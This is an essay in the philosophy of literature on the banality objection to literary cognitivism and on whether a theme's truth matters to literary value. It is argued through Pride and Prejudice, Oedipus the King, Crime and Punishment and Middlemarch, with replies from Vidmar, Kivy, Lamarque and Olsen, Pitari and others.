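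Vidmar also argues, more directly, that Stolnitz expects the wrong kind of content from literature, because human action does not follow laws as the natural world does. Some unhappily married women have affairs and others do not, so some novels are about Emma Bovary and others about Isabel Archer, the heroine of Henry James's *The Portrait of a Lady*. This answers the demand for "all" but not the demand for "most or few", since statisticians count things in human life that follow no strict law, such as divorces. Together, the two novels support only the conclusion that some unhappily married women have affairs and some don't.

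### Elizabeth's education

Goldman, in *Learning from Books*, draws a much longer lesson from the same novel. He reads it as a study of what mature moral judgement requires: perception not centred on oneself, empathy with people whose values differ from one's own, and a sense of one's own fallibility together with the strength of will to act. Elizabeth at first judges people by appearances and by how they treat her. She can't understand why her friend Charlotte accepts the foolish Mr Collins, because she projects her own feelings onto Charlotte. Darcy's letter undermines her view of herself, and she slowly learns to weigh conflicting evidence and to allow for motives she can't see. Darcy changes in a similar way, though the novel shows little of it directly.

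On this reading, each of the minor characters lacks something that full moral agency needs. Jane, Elizabeth's elder sister, is kind but assumes everyone's motives are as good as her own, so others can easily take advantage of her. Mr Bennet sees everybody's weaknesses but fails to act, even to protect his family. Lydia and Mrs Bennet have feelings but no judgement, while Charlotte and the bookish sister Mary lack feelings to guide their judgement. Wickham understands other people very well but uses this only for his own benefit.

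Goldman's lesson avoids both of Stolnitz's complaints. It does not mention Hertfordshire, though a reader reaches it by comparing these particular characters. It also has a definite quantifier. In *Philosophy and The Novel*, a review of Goldman's book on the subject, Skilleås reports that Goldman counts what moral agency entails among the conceptual truths readers can learn from fiction. If moral maturity requires empathy, then everyone who is morally mature has it, and we don't need a survey to establish this. The claim is not banal either, since Kant held that a man who helps others from duty, without any sympathy for them, acts with full moral worth.

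But a claim Kant would have disputed needs defending, and it is doubtful that Austen defends it. Goldman's treatment of Charlotte shows how much the reading depends on the reader. He counts Elizabeth's bafflement at Charlotte's marriage as a failure of empathy, which suggests that there is something in Charlotte's situation to empathise with. She is twenty-seven, has no fortune and wants a home. Yet he also lists her among the stunted characters, as a woman who judges without feeling. Another reader could think Charlotte sees her position more clearly than anyone else in the book. Skilleås notes that Goldman's readings typically have the form "this novel shows that ...". He asks whether the novel shows it or Goldman wants it to, and whether the instructor in such cases is the novelist or Goldman.

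That question loses some of its force if readers are not looking for instruction. In *Double vision*, a book on Shakespeare and moral philosophy, Zamir (2006) treats literature as a source of philosophical insight. Vidmar quotes a passage on *King Lear* in which Zamir lists some of the voices a person might consider when thinking about what children owe their parents. Edgar and Cordelia show that a child can forgive a parent, and that a child may be unable to tell a parent that he is loved. Hippolytus, in Racine's *Phèdre*, shows that kindness to a parent can be destructive. He spares his father the truth about his stepmother's passion for him, and dies of his father's curse. Zamir writes that all these voices should play a part in rational thought about the matter, but "none should simply be followed".

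*Pride and Prejudice* has voices of this kind too. Charlotte says that happiness in marriage is entirely a matter of chance, and Elizabeth laughs at her. A person deciding whether to marry could learn from both without working out whether Charlotte is right about all marriages or most of them. So for Zamir the problem of quantification hardly arises, because readers do not have to turn a voice into a general law before thinking about it. But they do have to judge between the voices. Mr Collins also has views on marriage, and a reader who gives them the same weight as Elizabeth's makes a mistake that Zamir's rule against simply following anyone does not explain. His account is convincing about how novels help people to think, but it offers less to someone who believes that she learned a particular moral truth from one.

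### Would a philosophy book pass?

All these replies suggest that a one-sentence summary is a poor way to find out what a book has to offer, since few books of any kind look impressive when summarized this way. Aristotle's account of virtue as a mean between extremes becomes "avoid extremes", which is close to the "nothing in excess" inscribed on the temple at Delphi long before he wrote. Vidmar makes a similar complaint about Descartes, who describes in mechanical detail how reason and passion push a gland in the brain in opposite directions, and then ends with the "disappointingly simple moral" that people with a strong will and knowledge of what is good can master their emotions.

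Stolnitz's own article can also be reduced to a banal sentence, that people learn little of importance from art, which many people who never read novels already believe. It also has a quantification problem, since he calls artistic truths "preponderantly" banal, a claim about most of them, based on a handful of works.

The sceptic has a good answer to this. "People learn little from art" is only the conclusion of Stolnitz's article, and a reader can go back to the arguments, restate them in her own words and look for mistakes. Descartes' reasons can also be paraphrased, though not in a single line. So under a fairer test, the paraphrase could be as long as necessary but would have to include some reason to believe the conclusion. Philosophy books can pass that test. Goldman's reading of Austen is a long paraphrase of this sort, and much richer than Stolnitz's. But if it contains everything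 the novel teaches, a student could skip the novel, and Skilleås asks whether novels read in this way are anything more than extended examples in a philosophy book.

The one-sentence test is fairest when applied to theories on which literary works exist to express propositions. *On the Banality of Literary Truths* (1997) defends such a theory against the charge that the propositions are too banal to be a work's purpose. Most cognitivists in this dispute take a different view. Zamir holds that some philosophical insights are available only through literature, and that readers miss them if they treat it as a way to make concepts more palatable. Vidmar says that some of literature's benefits "cannot be cashed out propositionally". Conolly and Haydar observe that "trivial insight" is a contradiction in terms, so if novels yielded only trivial truths, critics would have to stop calling them insightful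 or mean something else by the word. It seems likelier that a critic who calls Austen insightful has more in mind than a one-sentence lesson.

Stolnitz anticipates this reply and mocks theorists for whom artistic truths are "perhaps too tremulous" to be captured by science or ordinary experience. The mockery is deserved if nobody can say how to tell a reader who has gained such an insight from one who only feels that she has. But people can know things they can't put into words, and others can still check that knowledge. An experienced nurse may sense that a child is seriously ill before she can say why, and her colleagues can find out how often she is right. Cognitivists who say that Austen's lesson cannot be stated in a sentence need a comparable way to check what her readers have learned.

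The way *Pride and Prejudice* presents Wickham comes close to providing it. Austen tells most of the story from Elizabeth's point of view, and many first-time readers like Wickham and believe him. When Darcy's letter arrives, they find out that they too trusted a man because he was agreeable. No paraphrase can do this to them, because one that explains who Wickham is removes the chance to misjudge him. Such a reader learns something about the real world, since it is about herself, and she learns it from the story, so Stolnitz's dilemma does not apply. But this is a small piece of knowledge, covering one person on one occasion, and she could object that Austen controlled everything she knew about Wickham and would have fooled anybody.

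## Oedipus the King: can a reader learn what he or she already knows?

Most people who open *Pride and Prejudice* already believe that nobody should condemn a man without hearing his side, so it is hard to see how Austen could teach them this. Stolnitz makes this objection most directly when he discusses Sophocles' tragedy *Oedipus the King*.

Oedipus rules Thebes, where a plague is killing the people. An oracle says that the plague will end when the Thebans punish whoever killed Laius, their previous king. Oedipus curses the killer and starts an investigation. When the blind prophet Teiresias tells him that he is the killer, Oedipus accuses him of plotting against him. Teiresias is right. Years earlier, Oedipus had quarreled with a stranger at a place where three roads meet, and killed him. The stranger was Laius, who was Oedipus's father, and Laius's widow Jocasta, whom Oedipus then married,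 is his mother. She hangs herself, and he puts out his own eyes.

The critic Adrian Poole wrote that Oedipus' fate "opens our eyes to the gaps between being and doing and understanding". Oedipus is Laius' son and kills him, but understands neither fact until it is too late. Stolnitz, whom Vidmar quotes, replies that we have all acted without understanding and realised it afterwards. He suspects that readers of the play had already learned this, "at the cost of their own less dramatic pain". Poole's insight would then be one of the everyday truths that people gain "simply by living and learning", as Stolnitz puts it.

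This answer leaves out part of what Poole said. Everyone has acted without understanding, like the man who jokes about redundancies to a colleague who has just lost her job, but very few people have found out that they are not who they thought they were. Oedipus left Corinth, where he grew up, to avoid killing the man he took for his father, and he met Laius on the way. A fuller paraphrase might be that someone who is wrong about who he is can do the thing he is trying to avoid. That is less familiar than Stolnitz's version, but it also applies to fewer people, and Stolnitz could ask how many, as he did about hubris.

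### The banality argument

Stolnitz's answer to Poole is an instance of a general argument:

1. To learn a truth is to come to know something one did not know before.
2. The general truths that readers can take from a literary work are ones they already knew.
3. Therefore, readers do not learn general truths from literary works.

Sceptics usually support premise 2 with examples. The philosopher Richard Purtill, for instance, complained about platitudes. *Oedipus the King* contains a good example of a platitude. In the surviving text, the chorus ends the play by advising the audience to call nobody happy until he is dead. Aeschylus had given Agamemnon much the same line about thirty years earlier, so many Athenians must have known it before they saw the play.

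Examples like this can't show that every reader knew the lesson beforehand. Carroll gives the sceptics a stronger version of the objection that doesn't depend on surveying readers. Baccarini (2010), in *Reflective Equilibrium, Art and Moral Knowledge*, explains it with Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*. To understand the novel, a reader must already believe that murder is wrong, which is the belief a critic may say the novel offers us. Baccarini's second example is the film *Der Untergang*, about Hitler's last days. A viewer who knew nothing of what the Nazis believed and did would see only a sick man in a bunker, shouting at his generals.

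Someone who saw nothing wrong with killing a father or marrying a mother would not understand why Oedipus blinds himself. So no one can learn the moral truth from the play, because only people who already know it can follow the play.

This argument exaggerates what readers need to know. To follow a story, we usually need to know only what the characters believe, and we can often work that out as we go. Most modern readers of *Antigone* don't think that the gods demand burial for the dead, but they understand why Antigone risks her life to bury her brother. A child who had never thought about incest could see from Jocasta's suicide and the chorus's horror that something terrible had come to light. The child would have followed the play but would not yet know that incest is wrong, since a whole city can be mistaken.

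### Four claims about familiarity

Vidmar points out that people who call literature's truths familiar may mean any of four things:

- Readers already know the truths that literature presents.
- Readers could learn these truths in some other way.
- These truths are so well known that they are trivial.
- Readers need to bring some knowledge to a work in order to gain anything from it.

*Crime and Punishment* is a useful test because nobody needs to read it to learn that murder is wrong. Raskolnikov, a poor former student in St Petersburg, has a theory that extraordinary men may commit crimes for a great purpose. He also thinks, like a student he overhears in a tavern, that a spiteful old pawnbroker's money could do far more good than she does. He kills her with an axe, then kills her gentle half-sister Lizaveta, who has walked in on him. He spends much of the novel in fever and dread before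 confessing.

Readers who already know that murder is wrong can't learn this from Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, but they could still learn other things from it. Vidmar notes that critics have read the novel as an analysis of utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall results, and as a study of guilt and of poverty and drink in the city. Few readers know all of that beforehand. She adds that one reader may realise that they would have done what Raskolnikov did, while another may conclude that the rule against killing holds whatever the consequences.

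That last conclusion is not banal, because utilitarians reject it. But another reader could finish the novel thinking that the murders were wrong because they did no good, since Raskolnikov hides the stolen purse under a stone and never spends the money. The two readers can't both be right about why the murders were wrong, so at least one has not learned a moral truth. Vidmar has found something in the novel that readers did not already believe, but she still needs to explain how the novel gives them a reason to believe it.

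The claim that readers could learn the same truths elsewhere proves much less. Vidmar gives the example of knowing that there is no milk in the fridge. She could learn this by looking, by asking her sister or by remembering that she used the last bottle, and having several ways to learn it doesn't make the knowledge less valuable. The claim has little force except against people who think that some truths can be learned only from art. Stolnitz's remark about pain even suggests an advantage for literature. If people usually learn about acting without understanding by hurting themselves or others, it would be better to learn about it from Sophocles.

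The claim that literature's truths are trivial is the most radical of the four. Vidmar says that to establish it, Stolnitz would have to show that every potential reader already knows everything literature could teach, and that depicting what people know has no value. This asks too much of Stolnitz, who says only that artistic truths are "preponderantly" banal. But he does need to show more than that they are well known, since a truth everyone knows can still matter a great deal. In Tolstoy's *The Death of Ivan Ilyich*, a dying judge remembers an example from a logic textbook, which says that Caius is a man, men are mortal, and therefore Caius is mortal. He had always thought this reasoning was correct when applied to Caius, but not to himself.

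Many cognitivists readily accept that readers need some prior knowledge. Students need arithmetic before they can learn physics, but physics courses still teach them something new. Similarly, a reader has to know that murder is wrong to understand Raskolnikov's struggle, but she may learn something else from the novel. Carroll's stronger version of the banality argument works only if the truth readers must already know is the same one they are supposed to learn from the work.

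### Acting on what one knows

Vidmar, in *Truths and Trivialities of Literature*, argues that readers can benefit significantly from a work even when they already know the truth it conveys. Gibson has one of the best-known accounts of what these benefits might be. He takes the idea of acknowledgement from the philosopher Stanley Cavell, who pointed out that a man can know he is late without acknowledging it. He acknowledges it by apologising, say, or by hurrying. According to Vidmar, Gibson thinks that knowing something is not enough if we don't understand what this knowledge demands of us, and that literature can reveal these demands.

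Raskolnikov's two murders show how this might work. Readers know that it is as wrong to murder an unpleasant person as a pleasant one, but many are much more shocked by Lizaveta's death than by the pawnbroker's, and some were hoping a few pages earlier that Raskolnikov would get away with it. A reader who notices this about herself learns that she did not take the principle as seriously as she thought, though she learns no new moral principle.

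This seems to me a real gain, but only the beginning of acknowledgement in Cavell's sense. The man who is late acknowledges it to the people he has kept waiting, while a reader owes nothing to a pawnbroker who never lived. The reader can acknowledge that unpleasant people matter too only by how she treats the unpleasant people she knows. Some readers may do this, and others may enjoy feeling ashamed and then carry on as before.

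### Drawing the conclusion

Baccarini suggests more exactly how old beliefs can lead to something new. In an example he discusses from the philosopher Christopher Cowley, a vegetarian and a meat-eater have gone through all the facts and arguments about animals and still disagree. The vegetarian then takes the meat-eater to a slaughterhouse. Cowley hopes that the meat-eater will connect the living animal with the packaged meat at a "deeper than merely intellectual level", and so come to see animals radically differently.

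Baccarini thinks the meat-eater's problem was an ordinary intellectual one. She believed that it was wrong to inflict pain on harmless creatures, and she knew that the meat at the butcher's came from such creatures, but she had never connected the two beliefs. Seeing the slaughterhouse made them vivid to her, and she drew the conclusion. Baccarini thinks art can help people in the same way. The film *Born on the Fourth of July*, for example, can help viewers who already know the facts about a war see that patriotism does not mean supporting their country blindly.

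One literary example, which Vidmar discusses, is Theodore Dreiser's novel *An American Tragedy*. Clyde and Roberta are poor, and when Roberta becomes pregnant they try to get an abortion and fail. Dreiser's first readers knew that abortion was illegal. But Dreiser also shows that people treat a rich girl in Roberta's position as unfortunate and forgive her "mistake", while they call the same thing a crime when the girl is poor. A reader in 1925 might have known of both kinds of case and believed that the law should treat people alike, without having concluded that the law against abortion was unjust in practice.

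Lamarque replies to all these accounts, which he groups under the name "cognitive strengthening". Besides Gibson's acknowledgement, they include Gordon Graham's "enriched understanding" and Carroll's theory that literature clarifies our concepts, much as thought experiments do. Lamarque observes that their defenders now talk about "beliefs readers are likely to hold already" rather than newly discovered truths, so they have conceded Stolnitz's point and given what remains a new name.

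He is largely right about acknowledgement, which involves no new truth about the world, but he is wrong about the meat-eater. Someone who knows the axioms of geometry doesn't automatically know the theorems. Similarly, the meat-eater already held every belief that her conclusion rests on, but she didn't believe that eating meat was wrong until she drew that conclusion. So premise 2 of the banality argument can be false even when a work gives its readers no new information.

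The trouble with Baccarini's account is that a person can remove an inconsistency in more than one way. Instead of giving up meat, the meat-eater could decide that hurting animals is not so wrong. Baccarini answers that she should consider her other beliefs too. He favours reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her judgements about particular cases, her moral theories and her background beliefs until they fit together. An experience of a slaughterhouse or a film is only one thing to take into account, and it should change her views gradually.

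This caution is necessary because art can also corrupt people. Leni Riefenstahl's *Triumph of the Will* makes Nazism look magnificent, while Charlie Chaplin's *The Great Dictator* makes it look ridiculous and cruel. Baccarini, following the philosopher James O. Young, says that viewers can test both films against what they know about Nazism and its consequences, and that only Chaplin's passes. So the prior knowledge that seemed to make the lesson banal also allows viewers to reject a false one. A convinced Nazi, however, would test the films against other beliefs and might well prefer Riefenstahl's.

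### Can a platitude be the point of a play?

The replies so far mostly appeal to a benefit other than the bare general truth. In *On the Banality of Literary Truths*, Peter Kivy more boldly defended the theory that literary works exist to express propositions. The sceptic objects that Dostoevsky surely did not write hundreds of pages to tell us that murder is wrong.

People often go to great trouble to express something that everyone accepts. A town puts up a war memorial to say that we should remember the dead, even though nobody who reads the inscription disagrees. So a proposition can be banal and still be the purpose of a work. This helps the propositional theory more than it helps cognitivism, because visitors don't learn from the memorial that they should remember the dead.

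We could also look for a less banal proposition. In Sophocles' later play *Oedipus at Colonus*, the old Oedipus says that he suffered his deeds more than he acted them. Han-Pile (2025), in *‘I suffered my deeds more than I acted them’*, discusses this line using Hegel's distinction between a deed (*Tat*) and an action (*Handlung*). Roughly, a deed includes everything a person brings about, and an action only what he knew and intended. Most interpreters think that Oedipus confused the two and was wrong to take responsibility for killing his father and marrying his mother. They treat the deed as merely something he caused. Han-Pile argues that a tragic deed also has an intentional structure, which complicates their view.

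The question of whether we are responsible for what we do unknowingly has no familiar answer. A driver who kills a child through no fault of her own may feel she has to answer for it, and her friends may tell her she doesn't. Stolnitz's paraphrase, that we all act without understanding, doesn't address this question. But if interpreters still disagree about whether Oedipus was right to blame himself, a reader who sides with one of them needs reasons, and it is not clear that Sophocles supplies them. The Oedipus plays may be better at prompting people to think about responsibility than at showing them the truth about it.

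Kivy later put less weight on knowledge as a reason for reading. In *Once upon a Time*, published after his death, Kivy (2019) still maintains that novels are a legitimate source of knowledge and that readers may properly enjoy learning from them. But he says this is far from the main reason we read novels, which is that we like being told a story.

The same book also makes a different suggestion about what *Oedipus the King* teaches. Plato had complained that tragic poets copy only the appearances of things and know nothing of their real natures. Aristotle replied that the historian relates what happened and the poet what might happen, so poetry deals with general truths. Kivy takes him to mean that tragedies give us knowledge of possibilities. Oedipus's story is fictional, but we can learn from it that "such weirdly improbable things could happen".

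That is hardly a platitude. Aristotle explains that the audience knows such things could happen because tragedians use the names of people it believes existed, and whatever has happened must be possible. On this account, an Athenian who believed the legend knew before seeing Sophocles' play that a man could unknowingly kill his father and marry his mother. Someone who thought the poets had invented Oedipus would have learned something new if he had had a reason to believe it. Kivy notices a related difficulty, which is that Aristotle also praises a tragedy by Agathon in which both the names and the events are invented.

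### Familiar to whom?

Aristotle adds that poets need not keep to the traditional stories, because even these are "familiar only to a few". The same is true of many of the lessons that sceptics call banal. When Stolnitz writes that we have all acted without understanding, his "we" are adults who have made many mistakes and thought about them. A fifteen-year-old who reads *Oedipus the King* at school may never have done anything serious whose meaning became clear only later. Vidmar points out that Dreiser's novels, which described the everyday world of his contemporaries, show later readers how American cities grew. Whether a truth is familiar therefore depends on the reader, and the banality argument relies on an unstated premise about who is reading.

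Stolnitz could reply that some truths are trivial even though everybody has to learn them. It would be absurd to praise a mathematician for telling us that seven times eight is fifty-six, yet children do learn this from their multiplication tables. Stolnitz's complaint that art rarely advances knowledge is about discoveries, which have to be new to everyone. A lesson only has to be new to the person who learns it. Parents and teachers who think that novels teach children how to live do not usually mean that novelists have discovered something nobody else knew.

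The banality argument is therefore strongest for experienced readers and weaker for the young, or for people from a society very different from the author's. It would be weakest for a learner with no human experience, such as a machine. But these learners also have the least knowledge to test a story against. An adult who knows some history can recognize *Triumph of the Will* as propaganda, and has less to learn from *The Great Dictator*. A child who knows nothing about the Nazis could learn a lot from Chaplin's film, but if he saw Riefenstahl's first, he might believe that instead.

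## Middlemarch: does it matter to a novel whether its theme is true?

Suppose a reader learned a moral truth from a novel, one that was new to her and that she had good reason to believe. Lamarque and Olsen would still deny that this had anything to do with how good the novel was. One of their examples is George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, a novel about an English provincial town around 1830.

Dorothea Brooke, an earnest young woman, wants to do some great good in the world. She marries Mr Casaubon, a much older scholar, to help him with his life's work, but the work turns out to be worthless and he resents her. Tertius Lydgate, an ambitious young doctor, comes to Middlemarch to reform medicine and make discoveries in anatomy. He marries Rosamond Vincy, gets into debt furnishing a house for her, and ends up treating rich patients for gout.

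Lamarque and Olsen take *Middlemarch* to imply that people's best hopes and aspirations are "always thwarted by forces beyond human control" (quoted in Pitari's 2022 reply to their book, *In Defense of Literary Truth*). They think the novel would be just as good if that claim were false.

### What a theme does

The sentence about hopes and aspirations is a thematic statement, like the opening of *Anna Karenina*, though Eliot never wrote it down and readers have to formulate it themselves. Casaubon's useless notes have no connection with Lydgate's furniture bills, and Eliot began the two stories as separate works. But thinking of Dorothea and Lydgate as two people whose hopes come to nothing helps readers see why the stories belong in one book, and may help them notice parallels between the two marriages that they had missed.

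Critics can argue whether a thematic statement fits the work. The word "always" looks doubtful, because Rosamond's idle brother Fred becomes a contented farmer and marries the woman he has loved since childhood. "Beyond human control" doesn't fit Lydgate very well either. Eliot says he has "spots of commonness", which show in his opinions about furniture and women, and nobody forced him to propose to Rosamond. A better statement might be that people's circumstances and their own faults together defeat their best hopes. We can reach this conclusion just by reading the novel closely.

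Lamarque and Olsen say that debating whether real people's hopes always come to nothing means debating free will, which is a job for philosophers. A critic may join in, but in doing so he "has moved on from literary appreciation of *Middlemarch*".

Not every theme makes a novel worth reading as literature. According to Della Zazzera's *Truth and Art* (2013), Lamarque and Olsen distinguish perennial themes, such as freedom and responsibility, from topical ones, which interest a particular group of people for a while. The quarrels over parliamentary reform in *Middlemarch* would be a topical theme. Carroll objected that we can extract a perennial theme from almost any topical one, and we can easily turn the quarrels over reform into a theme about people's fear of change. Della Zazzera adds that Lamarque and Olsen call perennial themes interesting without explaining what makes them so. This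 is a serious gap because they use a theme's interest to explain its literary value, whereas their opponents use its truth.

### The propositional theory

They most need to defeat the propositional theory of literary truth, and they wrote their own version of it because they thought nobody had yet stated it well. On this theory, a literary work contains or implies general statements about the world. Appreciating the work requires readers to judge whether these statements are true, and the work is valuable because the statements are true and important. The theory would explain why people respect literature as they respect science and philosophy. It would also give critics the important job of identifying each work's general statements and judging whether they are true.

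Lamarque and Olsen accept that *Middlemarch* implies a general statement, but they think the theory relies on a vague notion of implying. Nothing about people in general follows logically from a story about a few invented ones. If "implies" just means "suggests", a novel suggests so many things that readers can't tell which they are supposed to judge. The only clear sense Lamarque and Olsen find is that readers use the statement to make sense of the events. But a false statement can help them do this as well as a true one. A historian can make sense of a village's behaviour at a witch trial by supposing that witches turn milk sour, without believing it.

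A defender of the propositional theory could reply that a false theme might make sense of a novel but would not make it worth reading. Lamarque and Olsen answer that whether content is interesting is "independent of judgments concerning truth". Lamarque has since given several examples. In the interview with Cools and Verheyen, he says that Kafka's vision of people crushed by a mindless bureaucracy is true of the world of *The Trial* but not, he would like to think, of human life in general. *King Lear* can be read as showing that the world is without meaning or, on a Christian reading, that suffering leads to redemption. These can't both be true of the world, but the play is powerful on either reading.

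A third example comes from Lamarque's 2009 textbook, which Yanal reviews in *The Philosophy of Literature*. In Euripides' *Hecuba*, a trusted friend murders the heroine's son for gold. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum had summed up the play as the thought that nothing human is ever worthy of trust. Lamarque finds this a good statement of the play's theme but a highly dubious claim about people. He concludes that truth about the world is "not always relevant to literary value".

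The claim that truth doesn't always matter to a work's literary value is easier to defend than the claim that it never does. The three examples show that a work can be great even if its theme is false or doubtful, but they don't show whether truth makes some works better. Holliday (2015) argues in a dissertation on literary value that truth is sometimes relevant to the value of fiction, and Lamarque's examples don't count against that.

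### Can a false theme be interesting?

Pitari thinks that content can't interest us unless it bears on truth. In his view, people find the theme of *Middlemarch* interesting because they want to know how far they control their own lives. He imagines a future in which somebody has settled the question of free will and nobody wonders about it any more. The novel would then lose much of its literary value, he says, and its few remaining readers would treat it as a historical document. He thinks something similar has already happened to George Meredith, a Victorian novelist nominated for the Nobel Prize seven times. Hardly anyone reads Meredith now, and Pitari thinks this is because his books deal largely with the political and social issues of his day.

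This prediction is doubtful. Everyone knows that they will die, but novels about dying still interest readers. Lamarque and Olsen can also explain Meredith's decline by saying that his themes were topical. More importantly, they can agree with Pitari that the theme of *Middlemarch* interests us because it is "possible and consequential". If readers are interested because they don't yet know whether their hopes are bound to fail, the truth of the theme can't be what interests them.

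But Pitari is right that readers' beliefs about the world affect what they find interesting. Suppose a novelist wrote a book as long and intricate as *Middlemarch* on the theme that left-handed people always thwart the best human hopes. Every disappointed character would have met one at the crucial moment. The theme would organise the story perfectly, but unless the novel was a joke, readers would find it silly. They take Eliot's theme seriously because it might be true. Virvidakis (2013), in *La critique littéraire a-t-elle besoin du concept de vérité ?*, quotes Currie's remark that explaining "interesting" without mentioning truth is "an unpromising strategy". A theme does seem to need to be at least believable.

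Virvidakis also gives an example about characters rather than theme. If everyone in a realistic novel reacted to events with a naivety unknown in real people, readers would think it a worse novel, unless it was a parody. Lamarque and Olsen allow critics to call a work plausible or authentic, but they think such words describe how well the work presents its content, without any comparison to the real world. This seems wrong. Dorothea keeps defending her husband to herself for some time after she has begun to find him disappointing, and readers can judge whether this is plausible only by what they know about disappointed people.

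So being right about disappointment may make a novel better, even if being wrong about free will would not make it worse. Lamarque also said that Milton's treatment of the Fall in *Paradise Lost* and Descartes' appeal to God to refute scepticism are both profound, though neither need be true. Conolly and Haydar reply similarly that a reader who doesn't believe the Fall happened can still admire how Milton connects Adam and Eve's sexuality with their awareness that they will die. Such a reader may well think that Milton is right about people.

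Two further theories look more promising for moral learning because they don't depend on a general sentence. Dorothy Walsh held that literature gives readers knowledge of what an experience is like, so a reader might come to know in imagination what it is like to be married to Casaubon. Lamarque and Olsen grant that a novel can offer an authentic experience but deny that this amounts to knowing a truth. Pitari objects that authentic gold is true gold, but an unmarried reader might find Dorothea's marriage entirely convincing and still be wrong about what such marriages are like. Nussbaum and Hilary Putnam treat literature as a kind of moral philosophy, and Nussbaum thinks that Henry James's *The Golden Bowl* expresses possible moral truths that plain philosophical prose cannot. Lamarque and Olsen reply that this makes moral education the purpose of literature and makes a novel's value depend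 on whether it improves its readers, and Pitari agrees. But their reply doesn't address Putnam's claim that novels don't present moral knowledge but do something for us that we need in order to gain it, which he could believe without ranking novels by their effects.

### What critics argue about

Lamarque and Olsen also appeal to what critics do. This is the no-argument argument, and in its simplest form it runs as follows:

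1. If the truth of a work's general claims mattered to its literary value, critics would argue about whether those claims are true.
2. Critics work out what a work's claims are but seldom argue about whether they are true.
3. Therefore, the truth of these claims does not matter to literary value.

Premise 1 assumes that critics argue about whatever matters to them, but people don't usually argue about things they all accept. If the lessons of novels are as familiar as Stolnitz says, critics have little reason to debate them. Cognitivists can therefore explain the critics' silence by appealing to the sceptic's own banality argument.

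In *The Morality of Middlemarch*, for example, Maitzen takes the novel's claims to be true without debating them. She explains that Eliot wants to encourage sympathy, which requires people to see things from other points of view, and that egotism is the main obstacle. Maitzen says that egotism is hard to counteract in life because of our characters, and in fiction because a novelist can tell only one thing at a time. Eliot deals with the difficulty openly in a chapter that begins with Dorothea, until the narrator breaks off to ask "but why always Dorothea?" and turns to Casaubon's side of the marriage. Maitzen's remark about egotism in life is a claim about real people, but it helps explain why Eliot wrote as she did, so it would be strange not to count it as literary criticism.

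Some critics do argue about truth. Rowe points out that much of the long debate over the end of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", where Keats writes that beauty is truth and truth beauty, is about whether those lines are true. Della Zazzera defends Lamarque and Olsen by arguing that a critic can ask whether the poem makes better sense if we take the lines as true, without committing herself to believing them. That is a possible way to read Keats, but it doesn't show that the critics who asked whether he was right were only asking how best to read the poem.

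Pitari adds the case of W. H. Auden, who came to think that his line "We must love one another or die" was a lie, because we die anyway. He changed "or" to "and", then cut the stanza, and finally rejected the whole poem as dishonest, but many readers have gone on admiring the original line. Pitari also mentions George Orwell's essay on *Gulliver's Travels*, in which Orwell argued that Swift's disgust with humanity was a distorted view of life, but that a writer could make a great work out of a view which "only just passes the test of sanity". Orwell considered truth in judging the book, which premise 2 says critics seldom do, and concluded that the book needed very little of it.

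Rowe also argues that factual errors damage literary works. In William Golding's *Lord of the Flies*, schoolboys on a desert island steal the glasses of a short-sighted boy called Piggy and use them to light fires. But lenses for short sight spread light instead of concentrating it, so they could not have started a fire. Rowe says readers who know this have to make an effort to suppress it, and can never be quite comfortable with the novel again. Della Zazzera replies that readers of fiction suppress such knowledge all the time, and that the boys' selfishness in taking the glasses is what matters. Golding could also have corrected the mistake by making Piggy long-sighted.

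Readers who notice the mistake about lenses count it as a flaw, if a small one, and this is difficult to explain if truth has no bearing on literary value. The mistake doesn't affect the moral of the story, though. A mistake about how boys behave would matter much more to someone who hoped to learn from the novel. In the 1960s six Tongan schoolboys spent more than a year alone on an uninhabited island, where they shared the work and looked after one boy who had broken his leg. One such case can't refute Golding, but a reader who had concluded from his novel that boys turn on each other without adults should be less confident after hearing of it, even if she thinks no less of the novel.

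Lamarque and Olsen could dismiss many of these examples by saying that the critics had moved on from literary appreciation, as they say of anyone who debates free will after reading *Middlemarch*. Virvidakis, following Novitz and the philosopher Alison Denham, complains that they are prescribing how critics should work, not describing how they do. If so, what critics do can't support the theory, because the theory decides in advance which parts of their work count as criticism. The prescription also suits some books badly. Mikkonen points out that readers can't properly understand a thesis novel, such as Harriet Beecher Stowe's *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, without recognising its thesis. Someone who admired how the evil of slavery unified Stowe's plot, but never saw that she was attacking slavery in the real world, would not have understood her book well.

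### Readers who do the testing

Kivy accepts that critics seldom argue about whether a novel's claims are true, but he thinks that readers do this for themselves. Critics help them see what a work suggests about life, and readers then consider whether it is true, both between sittings and after they have finished the book. Kivy regards this thinking as part of the experience of reading literature, so on his view premise 1 wrongly assumes that the argument would appear in criticism.

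His account suits *Middlemarch* well. Eliot published it in eight parts over about a year, and her first readers waited two months for most of them. A woman who had just read about Dorothea's engagement had plenty of time to think about her own. The account suits plays less well, because the audience has only the interval and the journey home for that kind of thinking.

We don't know how many readers do what Kivy describes. Della Zazzera mentions a survey in which 57.9 per cent of respondents agreed that they read novels "to learn something about people". This is some evidence that readers care whether novels are right about people, though not that they check. Lamarque and Olsen could also say that a reader who puts down *Middlemarch* to think about her own engagement has moved on from literary appreciation, just like the critic. But this is even less convincing for readers than for critics.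 A reader who never compared the novel's marriages with any she had known would seem to be missing something, and it would be odd to call her the better reader.

Kivy's reply is limited because the readers in his account rely on what they already know about life. He gives a reason to think that truth matters to them, but not that Eliot provides any support for what they come to believe. Mikkonen tries to find some argument in the novels themselves. He says that literary works persuade as orators do, by leaving out a premise or a conclusion for the audience to supply. Eliot shows Lydgate, an able man, whose marriage and debts ruin his career, and the reader adds that real people are like him, but a sceptic would want her to prove that premise.

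### What Lamarque grants

In the interview with Cools and Verheyen, Lamarque grants that literature does more than supply facts. He says that we need its imaginative treatment of ideas such as obligation and despair as well as the scientific and philosophical study of them. He would even be happy to speak of scientific and artistic truth, but he thinks that using the same word for both can mislead people, because scientific truth belongs to propositions and artistic truth to experiences. In the 2009 textbook he writes that readers undeniably learn "all kinds of things" from novels and poems, but he thinks it is a mistake to suppose that a serious work has to teach something.

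Yanal thinks this is inconsistent. He argues that a person learns something from an activity only if the activity gives her grounds for believing it, and that invented situations contain no real data. But this is the no-evidence argument, and the no-truth theory doesn't depend on it. Lamarque can consistently hold that people learn from novels and that this isn't what makes novels good.

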